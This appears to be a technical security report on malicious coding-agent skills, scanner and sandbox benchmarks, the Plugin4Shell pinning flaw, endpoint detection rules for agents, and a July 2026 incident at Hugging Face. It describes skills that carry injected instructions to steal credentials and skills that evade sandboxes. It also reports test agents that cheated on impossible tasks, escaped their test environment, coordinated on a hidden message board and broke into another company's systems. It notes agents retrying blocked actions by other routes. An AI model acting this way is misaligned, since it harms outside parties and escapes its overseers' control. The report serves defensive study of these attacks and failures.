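VirusTotal's recall differs by 66 percentage points between the two columns because the real skills are so alike. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.3% include instructions to install a fake prerequisite, as the ClawHavoc skills did. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the real skills that deliver malware, but fewer than 17% of those that steal data or credentials or raise their own privileges.

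Guo and colleagues warn that a test on real skills alone would put VirusTotal among the best detectors. This overstates its rank, because their own figures for separate types of harm put Sentry's scanner ahead of it on the real skills too. VirusTotal's very low rate of false alerts may partly reflect the choice of harmless skills, since all 4,000 had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. Snyk's rate of 2.1% is more informative than the company's own test on 100 popular skills, which raised no critical alerts.

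The scanners in the table that rely on a language model catch many more attacks, but they also flag between 15% and 37% of popular harmless skills. They are worse at catching attacks that rely on instructions alone. AI-Infra-Guard caught 75% of these, compared with about 99% of attacks that involve code. For skills that slip false or biased content into the agent's answers, AI-Infra-Guard caught 36% and Cisco's scanner caught 32%.

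Guo and colleagues also tested five older scanners for software packages and six older defences against prompt injection, and none reliably separated malicious skills from harmless ones. The tools with high recall flagged at least 87% of the harmless skills, and one flagged every skill. The others missed most of the malicious ones. Package scanners look for dangerous code and injection defences look for hostile text, but whether a skill is harmful often depends on whether its actions fit its stated task.

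Neither recall column predicts how a scanner will do against the next campaign, because the generated skills give each technique roughly equal weight, which no attacker does, and the real ones come mostly from two publishers. The benchmark is more useful for finding a scanner's gaps. For example, a scanner can miss all twelve real skills that attack the agent's goals, identity or order of instructions and still score 98% on the real set.

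### How SkillDetonate runs a suspect skill

Liu, Chen and colleagues had already run skills with decoy credentials and watched for the decoys in outgoing traffic. That method can lose track of a decoy if a script compresses or encrypts it before sending it. Ji and colleagues built SkillDetonate to follow the data through such changes:

1. SkillDetonate starts an ordinary coding agent in an isolated container and has it carry out the skill. In the tests this was OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Software below the agent records file access, program starts and connections.
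2. If the agent or a script opens a sensitive file, such as an SSH key, it receives a marker such as `#data1` in place of the contents. The real secret stays out of reach.
3. SkillDetonate follows the marker. If the model later writes `#data1`, that text must have come from the file. If a program reads a marked file, SkillDetonate also marks every file the program writes afterwards, whatever format they are in.
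4. If the skill writes new instructions during the run, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent in the same session, so that it carries them out as well.
5. SkillDetonate raises an alert if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list. It also raises one if the skill writes outside approved folders, or installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

Suppose a malicious version of the imaginary `report-formatter` skill has the model copy a `.env` file into a "backup note", which a script then compresses and uploads. The model receives `#data1` and writes it into the note. SkillDetonate marks the note and then the compressed file. It raises an alert when the script sends that file to an unfamiliar server, without having to assess whether "backup" was an honest description.

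This design depends heavily on the approved list. A legitimate skill may read a key from `.env` and send it to the service that issued it, which looks like theft if the service isn't on the list.

### What the detection rates mean

Ji and colleagues first tested SkillDetonate on 150 synthetic malicious skills and 50 harmless ones, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It detected 96.7% of the malicious versions and wrongly flagged three of the 150 harmless versions (2%). With so few false alerts, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 6%.

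They also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. Without the markers, detection hardly changed but false alerts rose to 16%, because reading a private file or opening a connection then looked suspicious by itself. Without the step that carries out newly written instructions, detection of one disguised form fell from 95% to 30%.

SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of the real MalSkillBench skills it was tested on, averaged over the same three forms. Ji and colleagues used only the 622 skills whose harm they could reproduce on Linux. They describe the result as a lower bound on recall, but excluding skills that won't run would, if anything, raise the measured rate. If SkillDetonate missed all 81 excluded skills, its recall on the full set would be about 77%.

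The scanner that Ji and colleagues list as Cisco's static version caught 98.6% of the original real skills but only about 10% of disguised ones. The "static" label is probably wrong, because they also record about 5,600 tokens of model use per skill, which a purely static scan wouldn't need. In MalSkillBench, Cisco's scanner caught at most 23% of the real skills without a language model and 98.2% with one. Ji and colleagues therefore probably tested the scanner with its model on, which would mean that disguises defeat more than simple pattern matching.

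Even a 2% rate of false alerts is a burden on a large registry. Help Net Security reports that ESET found more than 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000. At SkillDetonate's measured rates:

true alerts = 3,000 × 0.873 ≈ 2,619

false alerts = 897,000 × 0.02 ≈ 17,940

precision = 2,619 ÷ (2,619 + 17,940) ≈ 13%

About one alert in eight would be correct. ESET counted about 600 malicious skills among 60,000 in March, and at that share about 31% of alerts would be correct. A run takes about two and a half minutes, so testing 900,000 skills would take 100 machines 16 days. A company with 200 skills could test them all on one machine in less than nine hours and could expect about four false alerts, which a reviewer can handle.

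### What one run can miss

Most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills happened because the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out. In other cases, the attacker's server no longer existed or the skill needed an account that the testers hadn't set up. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit.

Gemini CLI accepted far more of Yang and colleagues' malicious skill files than Qwen Code did, so an instruction that the test agent ignores may still work on a user's agent. A company should therefore run the test with the same agent and model that its staff use, which SkillDetonate allows.

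Repeating the run helps if the agent's behaviour varies. If it follows a harmful instruction in 70% of runs, one run misses the attack 30% of the time, and three independent runs all miss it about 3% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the skill activates only on a certain date, when a particular file is present or in a second session, and none of the runs meets the condition. A skill can also try to detect the sandbox and behave harmlessly there.

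*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), published in November, likewise warns that one run without a malicious action doesn't show that a skill is harmless. The sandbox it describes records the harmful actions it blocks, so an attempted theft counts as evidence even if it fails. The analysis also separates what the skill's files contain from what the test agent wrote about them, because an agent's remark that it had refused to send something could otherwise look like evidence against the skill.

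Existing detection rules can also be used in sandboxes. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox from Permiso Security that applies Sigma, YARA, NOVA and Snort rules (Snort examines network traffic) and decrypts the skill's web traffic. A rule for scripts that read `.env` files may raise too many false alarms on a developer's laptop but be useful in a container where only one skill is running.

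### Approved skills that change later

A sandbox result, like a scan, applies to one version of a skill on one day. The security company Noma has claimed that skills resist later changes. This is partly true, because an MCP server can change its tools mid-session, whereas an installed folder stays the same until something rewrites it. But the folder doesn't always determine the agent's behaviour.

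In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment with a skill called brand-landingpage, which builds a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill's file and found no malicious line. The skill referred the agent to a web page for instructions on installing Stitch's software, as a legitimate skill might, but AIR owned the page's domain. The German blog post *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner* reports that the link first led to the real documentation and that AIR replaced the page after the skill had spread.

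According to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026), scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed the skill. They examined its folder, which never had to change because an outside address controlled the agent's behaviour. Snyk has a category for such addresses but rates them as a medium risk, so a company that blocks only critical findings would let such a skill through.

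AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents and collected only users' email addresses. The Hacker News (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed the number and that AIR was about to launch its own marketplace for skills. Whatever the number, the weakness is real, and it also affects the curated collections that Trail of Bits recommends, because a popular collection on GitHub had reviewed and accepted the skill. Hoppe found it still there in September. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to check who owned the linked domain.

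Attackers on skills.sh published copies of existing skills under similar names, Zenity Labs, a security research group, found, according to TechRadar. The copies were harmless at first. After they had gained many downloads, the attackers added instructions to collect SSH keys, cloud logins and other credentials and send them out. One family of copies was installed 1.7 million times, but it isn't clear how many of those installs came after the change.

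Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity reported. That protects new users, but people who had already installed a copy have to delete it themselves. A company therefore needs a list of the skills on its machines to search for reported names. Zenity also found hundreds of reserved names with empty packages behind them. A scan of an empty package will find nothing, so a registry has to scan again whenever the content changes.

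### Plugin4Shell: pins that agents did not check

The usual protection against such changes is to pin the code to one version. Git, which most projects use to store their code, identifies each saved version, or commit, by a hash computed from its contents and history. A marketplace can list the hash of the reviewed commit, and the agent should then install exactly that code.

Many skills and plugins have no such protection. Red Hat (2026) describes plugins without pins or content hashes, where each installation fetches whatever the repository contains at that moment. One malicious commit then reaches everyone who installs afterwards. Claude Code lets a publisher set a version for a plugin, and users receive an update only when that version changes, according to Anthropic's documentation. If the publisher doesn't set one, Claude Code uses the commit's hash instead. Because the publisher chooses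 the version number, it can't prove that the code is the code somebody reviewed.

In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each requested a plugin's pinned commit but didn't verify which commit they had received. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still looked intact. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* identifies the missing step as a final check of which commit is active after the download.

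The flaw could also affect plugins that users had already installed, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the agent would fetch the plugin again without any action by the user.

An attacker still had to be the plugin's author or take over its repository. AIR says it found 925 skills hijacked from their maintainers and used by 134,000 agents, though these too are the company's own figures. The flaw in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also depends on ambiguous names, which GitHub rejects but some other hosts accept. AIR says using only GitHub doesn't protect Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw.

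AIR found the flaw in May and told the four companies in June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 18 September. Google had retired Gemini CLI without fixing the flaw, so existing installations remain exposed. A marketplace can't solve the problem alone, because the agent running on the user's machine chooses which code to install.

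Noma's claim therefore holds only if the skill contains everything it needs, comes from a commit that somebody has verified, and stays unchanged until a person approves an update.

### A check for remote references and version pins

A company can require its reviewers to approve a skill only if every outside reference meets the condition in the second column.

| What the skill refers to | Condition for approval |
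|---|---|
| A page of instructions for the agent | The folder contains a reviewed copy, and the skill doesn't send the agent to the live page |
| A program or script to download | The approval record gives an exact version and the file's hash |
| A software package | The skill names an exact version, which the company serves from its own copy |
| A service that receives data | A reviewer has confirmed who owns the address, and the data fits the skill's task |
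| The repository of the skill or plugin | The approval record gives the full commit hash, and updates wait for a new review |

Software can find the references and detect later changes. This illustration in Python compares a skill with the record from its approval. `fetched_commit` is the hash that `git rev-parse HEAD` returns after the download, which is the check the four agents left out:

```python
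import hashlib, re
from pathlib import Path

LINK = rb"https?://[^\s<>\"'`)\]]+"

def read_all(folder):
    return {str(p.relative_to(folder)): p.read_bytes()
            for p in sorted(Path(folder).rglob("*")) if p.is_file()}

def fingerprint(files):
    total = hashlib.sha256()
    for name, data in files.items():
        total.update(name.encode() + b"\0" + hashlib.sha256(data).digest())
    return total.hexdigest()

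def problems(folder, fetched_commit, record):
    files = read_all(folder)
    links = {link.decode(errors="replace")
             for data in files.values() for link in re.findall(LINK, data)}
    found = ["unreviewed link: " + x for x in sorted(links - set(record["links"]))]
    if fetched_commit != record["commit"]:
        found.append("the download is not the approved commit")
    if fingerprint(files) != record["fingerprint"]:
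        found.append("a file has changed since approval")
    return found
```

`read_all` includes hidden files, because a skipped file could change without an alert. `fingerprint` combines the names and contents of all the files into one hash, so changing, adding or deleting a file changes the hash. `problems` lists every web address that isn't in the record, then compares the commit and the fingerprint with the recorded ones.

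At the first review the record is empty, so the function lists every link. For brand-landingpage, the list would have included the address AIR controlled, and the first row of the checklist would have ruled out sending the agent there for instructions. For a cloned skill from skills.sh, the fingerprint would have changed when the attackers added their instructions. The commit comparison covers Plugin4Shell if it runs before the agent loads the plugin.

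The link search misses addresses that a script puts together while it runs and addresses without `http` in front. A sandbox run can reveal either kind of connection if the script gets as far as connecting. The fingerprint can also produce false alerts, because Python may save compiled files in the skill's folder the first time a script runs. Making the folder read-only prevents this. Ji and colleagues point out that checking for changes also breaks skills that update themselves.

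Pins also delay security fixes. If a package in an approved skill turns out to be vulnerable, every machine keeps that version until somebody reviews the new one. A company that pins its skills therefore also has to watch for vulnerability reports.

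## June to November 2026: ordinary agents set off rules meant for attackers

Security companies wrote many of their rules to detect actions that legitimate programs rarely take, such as decrypting passwords saved in a browser. Coding agents now take some of these actions during ordinary work. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of Windows alerts from June 2026 and concludes that rules that used to fire almost only on malicious activity now also fire on harmless agents.

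### A week of alerts on Windows

Sophos has blocking rules, which stop an action, and silent rules, which only record it. The table covers programs that coding agents started, grouped by the attacker's aim that each rule is meant to detect. Sophos counted machines, so an agent that repeats one action all day doesn't inflate the figures.

| Blocking rules | Share | Silent rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
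| Credential access | 56.2% | Evasion | 38.5% |
| Execution | 28.8% | Command and control | 34.0% |
| Programs with a low reputation | 4.1% | Execution | 11.1% |
| All others (calculated) | 10.9% | All others (calculated) | 16.4% |

A program has a low reputation if Sophos has little record of it elsewhere. Sophos would normally have no record of a program that an agent has just compiled for its user. None of the low-reputation programs that Sophos examined looked malicious.

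One rule accounts for 42.6% of the credential hits. It fires when a program decrypts browser logins through DPAPI, a Windows function that protects data for one user account. In one example, Claude Code used `/browse`, a browser-control skill from the popular GStack pack, and the skill started PowerShell to decrypt the logins. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but says the rule was right to fire. The command line doesn't help an analyst judge whether the activity is harmless, because PowerShell received the encrypted data as input and the command doesn't show which logins it decrypted.

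In another session, Claude Code closed the user's browser, ran a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials, and listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager. It was running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Sophos leaves open whether the activity was malicious.

At 06:47:35, Codex tried to download the Python installer from python.org, the official site, using the Windows tool `certutil`. Attackers often download files this way, and Sophos blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later with a different output path, and then several more times. Ten minutes after the first attempt, it switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows tool, which a different rule blocked. Changing tools after a block used to suggest a live intruder rather than a simple script, but agents now do it as routine troubleshooting.

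Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, used PowerShell to write a script into the folder of programs that Windows starts at login. The file name refers to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have the script's contents and couldn't confirm its purpose.

These cases show that the overlap exists, but not how common it is. Sophos doesn't give the number of machines, so a company can't work out how many alerts to expect per agent. The sample may also be small, since the four credential rules' shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5% match counts of 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Larger totals could round to the same percentages, but if the total was 47, a single popular skill pack could account for much of the largest share.

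The Hacker News (2026) notes that the figures cover only one vendor's customers. A single week of data also can't establish a trend, although Sophos says "the trend line is clear". Sophos didn't publish a verdict on each alert, so nobody can calculate the rules' precision from these figures.

### A tunnel, a dashboard and two readings

On 23 July 2026, two searches led researchers at Elastic to the same Mac. One started from a domain with a bad reputation on VirusTotal, the other from a group of behaviour alerts. Elastic reconstructed the activity from the machine's logs but could not determine whether it was an attack.

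The Mac had been setting off alerts for three days. On 20 July Elastic's software classified a VPN program as malicious. The next day a Python script in the temporary folder fetched data from an analytics service, and the ordinary tool `cat` changed a file in which Claude Code keeps its memory of a project. Elastic suggests that the agent may simply have updated its own notes through a shell. On 22 July there was a spike in the number of programs that agents started. Four things happened under Claude Code on the 23rd:

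1. Claude Code ran with options such as `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, so it needed fewer approvals.
2. A shell used `curl` to try the login page at a public web address until the page answered. It then sent a user name and password and requested a summary of spending. The address came from localhost.run, a free service that gives a program on someone's computer a public address. A similar request went to an address from Cloudflare's tunnel service and also asked for advertising figures.
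3. Cloudflare's program `cloudflared` published a local service. It opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which sends visitors back through it, so the firewall doesn't have to accept incoming connections. A second tunnel program, ngrok, was in the project folder.
4. The session wrote LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs at login. Their names suggest that they kept a server and its tunnels running. One was a watchdog that ran every 60 seconds.

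These steps may have overlapped, since a login through a tunnel needs a tunnel that already works.

The events can be read as an attack in which somebody used the agent to open a way into the Mac that would survive a restart. The repeated login attempts resemble malware trying to reach its server, the credentials went to an anonymous address, and the status messages were in Cyrillic script.

One possible explanation is ordinary work, in which a developer wanted to reach an advertising dashboard from elsewhere, and Claude Code published it, tested the login and kept it running. This explains more of the details. The LaunchAgents had related names, and the session also searched for related processes, as someone checking a set of services would. The Cyrillic text shows only what script somebody writes in. But this explanation holds only if the public addresses led back to a service the developer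 was entitled to use, and the network records don't prove that. Reading the session transcript or talking to the developer would probably settle the question.

The company should close the tunnel and change the password even if the developer had good intentions. A private dashboard may have been open to the internet with only that password protecting it, and the password was in a command line, so any log that recorded the full command now contains it.

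### Which rules fired, and why

The LaunchAgents set off Elastic's rule "Persistence via GenAI Tool", the only rule named for an alarming outcome that also refers to agents. Elastic's software classified ngrok as a malicious file. Another rule recorded the search for running processes.

Two network rules caught the tunnels. Elastic's *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service* (2025) lists Cloudflare's tunnel addresses by name, along with ngrok, Google Drive, Slack and many others. It doesn't list localhost.run, whose addresses end in `lhr.life`. Elastic's *Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* (2025) caught those because it covers more than 40 domain endings, including `.life`. Neither rule would have matched if localhost.run had used a `.com` address.

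Both rules fire only if the same program on the same machine hasn't contacted that domain in the past seven days. This reduces repeated alerts about a familiar service, but a temporary tunnel with a new name counts as a new domain.

A rule that searches for `--dangerously-skip-permissions` doesn't match `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, because the longer option has only one hyphen before "dangerously". Searching for `dangerously-skip-permissions` matches both.

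Elastic's existing correlation rule, which groups alerts under one agent, would have been of limited use here. It excludes some detections, including "Persistence via GenAI Tool", and counts only alerts from endpoint software, so it leaves out alerts from the two network rules.

### How many alerts a company would get

The session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured had 64 program starts in ten seconds. Suppose a company has 200 developers, each with an agent active for four hours a day at that rate:

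program starts per developer = 64 ÷ 10 × 3,600 × 4 = 92,160

program starts per day = 92,160 × 200 ≈ 18.4 million

A rule that wrongly fires on one program start in a million would produce about 18 false alerts a day. If each took an analyst ten minutes to review, they would take three hours a day. Fifty rules with the same error rate would produce about 920 false alerts a day.

This is an upper bound for one agent per developer, because the ten seconds were a burst of activity. An agent starts no programs while the model writes a long reply or the user reads one. At a tenth of the rate, the single rule would produce about two false alerts a day and the fifty rules about 90. Improving each rule would help, but few rules for program starts can be that precise when agents and attackers use the same tools. A company can reduce the number of alerts more by deciding which matches should trigger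 one.

| Type of rule | Example | What happens when it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry signal | Claude Code starts a shell | The system stores the event at low severity and alerts nobody |
| Outcome rule | A program decrypts saved logins or adds itself to the programs that start at login | An alert, even if an approved agent is the parent |
| Correlation rule | A tunnel and a LaunchAgent appear under the same agent | One alert that lists the related events |

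Elastic recommends much the same division, treating the programs an agent starts as context until secrets, tunnels or persistence appear. Some of those programs look alarming on their own. One command on the Mac read Claude Code's login token from the system's password store and printed it, which Elastic says is documented behaviour.

Correlating signals reduces false alerts most when the signals have no common innocent cause. Suppose the 200 developers run 2,000 agent sessions a day, 1% of which open a tunnel and 1% of which write a LaunchAgent. If the two were independent, a rule that requires both would fire about once every five days. But a developer who wants a permanent public address needs both. If a quarter of the 20 tunnel sessions also write a LaunchAgent, the rule fires five times a day.

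### A correlation rule for the Mac case

A tunnel alone is weak evidence. detection.fyi's *Process Initiated Network Connection To Ngrok Domain* lists legitimate use as a source of false alerts and leaves the severity to company policy. LaunchAgents are also common on developers' Macs. The following illustration, in Elastic's query language, looks for both under the same agent:

```
FROM logs-endpoint.events.process-*, logs-endpoint.events.network-*,
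     logs-endpoint.events.file-*
| EVAL agent_id = CASE(
    TO_LOWER(process.parent.name) IN ("claude", "codex", "cursor"),
    process.parent.entity_id, NULL)
| EVAL signal = CASE(
    destination.domain LIKE "*.lhr.life"
      OR destination.domain LIKE "*.trycloudflare.com"
      OR destination.domain LIKE "*.ngrok-free.app", "tunnel",
    file.path LIKE "/Users/*/Library/LaunchAgents/*.plist"
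      AND event.type != "deletion", "launch agent",
    NULL)
| WHERE agent_id IS NOT NULL OR signal IS NOT NULL
| INLINE STATS agent_ids = VALUES(agent_id) WHERE agent_id IS NOT NULL
| EVAL family = MV_APPEND(process.Ext.ancestry, process.entity_id)
| EVAL session = MV_INTERSECTION(agent_ids, family)
| WHERE signal IS NOT NULL AND session IS NOT NULL
| STATS kinds = COUNT_DISTINCT(signal), programs = VALUES(process.name)
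    BY host.id, session
| WHERE kinds == 2
```

`agent_id` records the agent's identifier whenever it starts a program. `signal` marks connections to tunnel services and changes to LaunchAgents. `INLINE STATS` and `session` link each marked event to an agent through its ancestors, as Elastic's correlation rule does. `family` also includes the program itself, because Claude Code can write a file with its own editing tool without starting another program. The last lines group the marked events by machine and agent and keep only the groups that contain both kinds of event.

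The query doesn't require events to happen in a fixed order. A fixed order suits rules such as Elastic's *Suspicious Installer Package Spawns Network Event*, where one process starts and then opens a connection within 15 seconds. On the Mac, several processes did the work, possibly over hours. The rule should therefore search about a day of events, and the logs must include the ancestor processes of each program that causes a file or network event.

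The query also matches no matter which program writes the file. Elastic's *Persistence via Suspicious Launch Agent or Launch Daemon* lists shells, Python and `curl` as suspicious writers but not PlistBuddy, the Apple tool that configured the watchdog.

The rule still misses tunnel services that aren't on its list, and agents that appear in the log as `node` or `bun`. It also misses cases where the user restarts Claude Code between the tunnel and the LaunchAgent, because the two events then belong to different processes. Grouping by machine and user would catch these cases, but would also combine unrelated work. Once macOS restarts the tunnel at the next login, the agent is no longer an ancestor of the tunnel process. A match shows that somebody probably made a service on the computer permanently reachable from outside, but not whether that was an attack.

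### Exempting known agents

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to ignore everything an approved agent starts. That can work if the attacker and the agent use separate processes. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes a Linux machine in March 2026 on which at least two groups of intruders were active while the owner used Codex. The owner complained to Codex about loud fans, and Codex suggested slowing the processor. The fans went quiet, but the hidden cryptocurrency miner that had caused the noise kept running.

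The owner then installed Huntress's monitoring software, which raised alerts about both the intruders and Codex. One Codex command checked whether the owner's web application was responding, which looked like an intruder searching for local services. Huntress's analysts used Codex's session and chat logs to distinguish its activity from the intruders'. Exempting Codex would have removed the false alerts about it without hiding the intruders' own processes.

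The same exemption fails when the attacker works through the agent. The Nx malware started agents that its victims had already installed, and a malicious skill's script also runs under an agent. On the Mac, exempting Claude Code's descendants would have hidden all four steps. Elastic reviewed a Cursor session that tried to extract login tokens from a Mac's password store. Security software blocked the attempt, which would have succeeded if the company had exempted Cursor from the rule that blocked it.

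Sophos and The Hacker News both recommend deciding rule by rule. The Hacker News suggests limiting execution alerts by the agent's parent process, its working folder or the reputation of a download's source, and keeping the rules for credentials. Applied to the cases from June and July, that could look like this:

| Behaviour | What to do with the rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Oddly formatted PowerShell | Narrow it | The formatting does no harm, and Sophos has already tightened its rule |
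| `certutil` downloading an installer | Exempt agents only for named publishers' sites | An agent can also download malware |
| Running a newly compiled program | Exempt the project's build folder | The exemption also covers anything a skill puts there, so other rules must stay on |
| Decrypting browser logins | Keep it | A misled agent could steal every saved password |
| Writing start-up files | Keep it | The file can outlast the session and the agent |

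Exemptions should be as narrow as possible. Elastic's rule for sensitive files exempts Claude's Windows program only when it reads one file in Claude's own data folder. Reading any other file on the rule's list still triggers an alert.

If a company keeps a rule that blocks the decryption, GStack's browsing skill may not work, and users may then ask for a much broader exemption. The company could instead give the agent a separate browser profile without saved passwords, so that the skill has nothing valuable to decrypt. The Hacker News also advises disabling Claude Code's permission bypass through centrally managed settings if many of the alerts come from sessions that use it.

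### What agents report about themselves

System logs show which programs ran, but not which request from the model led to them. Agents can supply that link. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields from three sources:

- Hook events contain the tool, the command or file, and the MCP server involved.
- System-call events identify the agent at the root of a group of processes.
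- Transcripts provide the model's name, the session's title and often its approval mode.

A session identifier joins them, so an analyst can start from an unexpected connection and find the tool requests in the same session. This would have saved some guesswork on the Mac, where Elastic had no record of the arguments `cloudflared` started with and had to reconstruct a typical command.

Rules that look for permission-bypass flags miss approvals given in a settings file. Sysdig's approval-mode field avoids this problem because it holds the mode in effect, however the user set it. Other fields list newly added hooks, plugins, MCP servers and permissions, so rules don't have to search the settings file for them.

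A hook can also stop an action. CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026) presented an experimental tool in May that sends each tool request to Falco before the agent carries it out. Falco can allow the request, deny it or have the user decide. This illustration for a company that forbids public tunnels uses Prempti's fields:

```yaml
- rule: Deny public tunnels
  desc: The agent requests a program that publishes a local service
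  condition: >
    tool.name = "Bash"
    and (tool.input_command contains "cloudflared"
         or tool.input_command contains "ngrok"
         or tool.input_command contains "localhost.run")
  output: "Company policy forbids public tunnels (%tool.input_command)"
  priority: WARNING
  source: coding_agent
  tags: [coding_agent_deny]
```

The agent receives the `output` text and can explain the refusal to its user. A monitoring mode logs matches without blocking them, so a company can first check how often the rule would interfere. Unlike Falco's system-call monitoring, Prempti also runs on macOS and Windows. At its release, it supported only Claude Code.

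The rule matches only what the request contains. If the request is `bash start.sh` and the script starts the tunnel, none of the three names appears. In *Introducing Prempti*, Grasso gives a similar example in which an agent compiles and runs a program. Falco receives both commands but no record of what the program does. He recommends Falco's system-call monitoring for such cases and warns that Prempti is not a sandbox.

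### When those reports can be false

How far a defender can trust an agent's reports depends on what the attacker has compromised. Prompt injection misleads the model, but the program around it still writes the log and calls the hooks, so the record of tool requests should be accurate even if the model's summary to the user describes a theft as a backup.

Malicious code that runs under the user's account is a bigger problem. A skill's script can edit the settings that register the hook, or change the transcript afterwards. A plugin function inside the agent's process could interfere before the agent reports anything. Sysdig describes the approval mode in Claude's hook events as "self-reported", so an agent under an attacker's control could report that it asks for approval when it doesn't.

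A defender can compare the two kinds of record. If the system-call log shows a new shell under Claude Code without a matching tool request, the hook may be off or something may have bypassed it. A rule based on this comparison needs exceptions for hooks and other commands that run without a request from the model. The company can also notice a missing report only if it knows from another source that the agent was active.

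Immediately copying each event to another machine protects the events that the agent reported before the attack. A script on the user's computer also cannot reach a vendor's audit log, though it may still influence what the agent sends. The log covers only what reached the vendor's servers, and the customer may have chosen not to let the vendor keep that data.

These records also need protection. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) examines the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity leave on a computer, which can hold login tokens, API keys and cloud credentials. A company that collects whole agent folders for its investigators would copy those secrets too. Sysdig redacts free text in the tool input it records, which lowers the risk but may also remove evidence.

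### Process ancestry in YARA

Process ancestry became available to some YARA rules in October 2026. VirusTotal runs many uploaded files in sandboxes, and users can write YARA rules over the results. Previously, a rule could check which commands ran but not which program had started which. VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) introduces two fields: `parent_name` for the program directly above a process and `ancestor_names` for the whole chain. The rule for the Nx attack could then take this form:

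```
import "vt"

rule package_installation_starts_unsupervised_agent
{
  condition:
    for any p in vt.behaviour.processes_list : (
      p.name icontains "dangerously-skip-permissions" and
      for any a in p.ancestor_names : ( a icontains "npm" )
    )
}
```

The rule checks each process in the sandbox report for the flag, then looks for npm anywhere above it in the process tree. `icontains` ignores capitalization, and it suits this data because sandboxes write process names in different ways. Some include the full command line, but at least one gives only the program's name. The flag is missing from that sandbox's reports, so the rule can't match them.

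VirusTotal tested the fields on ordinary malware, using a rule that matches when a script starts a Microsoft developer tool and the tool then writes a copy of a browser's login database. Among 420 malicious and 324 clean files, checking all ancestor processes caught five malicious files that checking only the parent missed. Neither check matched a clean file. In one of the malicious spreadsheets, the developer tool had started a second copy of itself, so the script was two levels above that copy.

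Five files are 1.2% of the malicious set, a small gain for a single rule. The rule matched none of the 324 clean files, but its true rate of false matches could still be almost 1%. An earlier draft of another VirusTotal rule matched 19 of 43 clean files because it expected a particular program to start the Windows process `lsass.exe`, and the sandboxes recorded a different one. Recording some normal sessions before writing rules about agents would help catch similar mistakes.

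The illustrative rule also needs a Linux or macOS sandbox with a coding agent installed, because the Nx script would not have started an agent anywhere else.

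## July to October 2026: agents break into other systems with no attacker directing them

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents with no attacker directing them broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the test environment through flaws in a package server, then searched Hugging Face for clues about the test.

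METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

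To OpenAI, these agents had exceeded their task. Hugging Face saw an outside intrusion and at first didn't know whose model was behind it.

### Who noticed what, and when

The agents kept their message board on the package server, a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran so that agents could install software without internet access. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, METR's investigation and Hugging Face's first disclosure. The delays are calculated from the times in those sources.

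| Noticed | By whom | What they noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Two weeks after the first message |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | A port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which respond | About a day at most after agents became administrators of the package server |
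| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring, after the server failed | An unauthorised user and new plugins on the server | Nine days after agents became administrators |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | Several security signals that fitted together | About two days after agents first read data from one of its servers |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Unusual requests to an identity service | Eleven days after agents regained internet access |
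| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | Nine days after agents first read Hugging Face's data |

OpenAI doesn't say how its team noticed the activity in May. In June an ordinary network rule detected the port sweep, which responders traced to ExploitGym. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the July outage, OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the importance of the message board, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

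Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the report as an account of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. More detection rules would not have helped on 27 June, because the people who received the alert already had most of the information they needed.

Much less is public about how Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which a language model sorts security events and software looks for connections between them. It doesn't specify which signals raised the alarm, when they did so or which logs they came from. The agents first read data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. The disclosure, published on Thursday 16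 July, places the detection "earlier this week".

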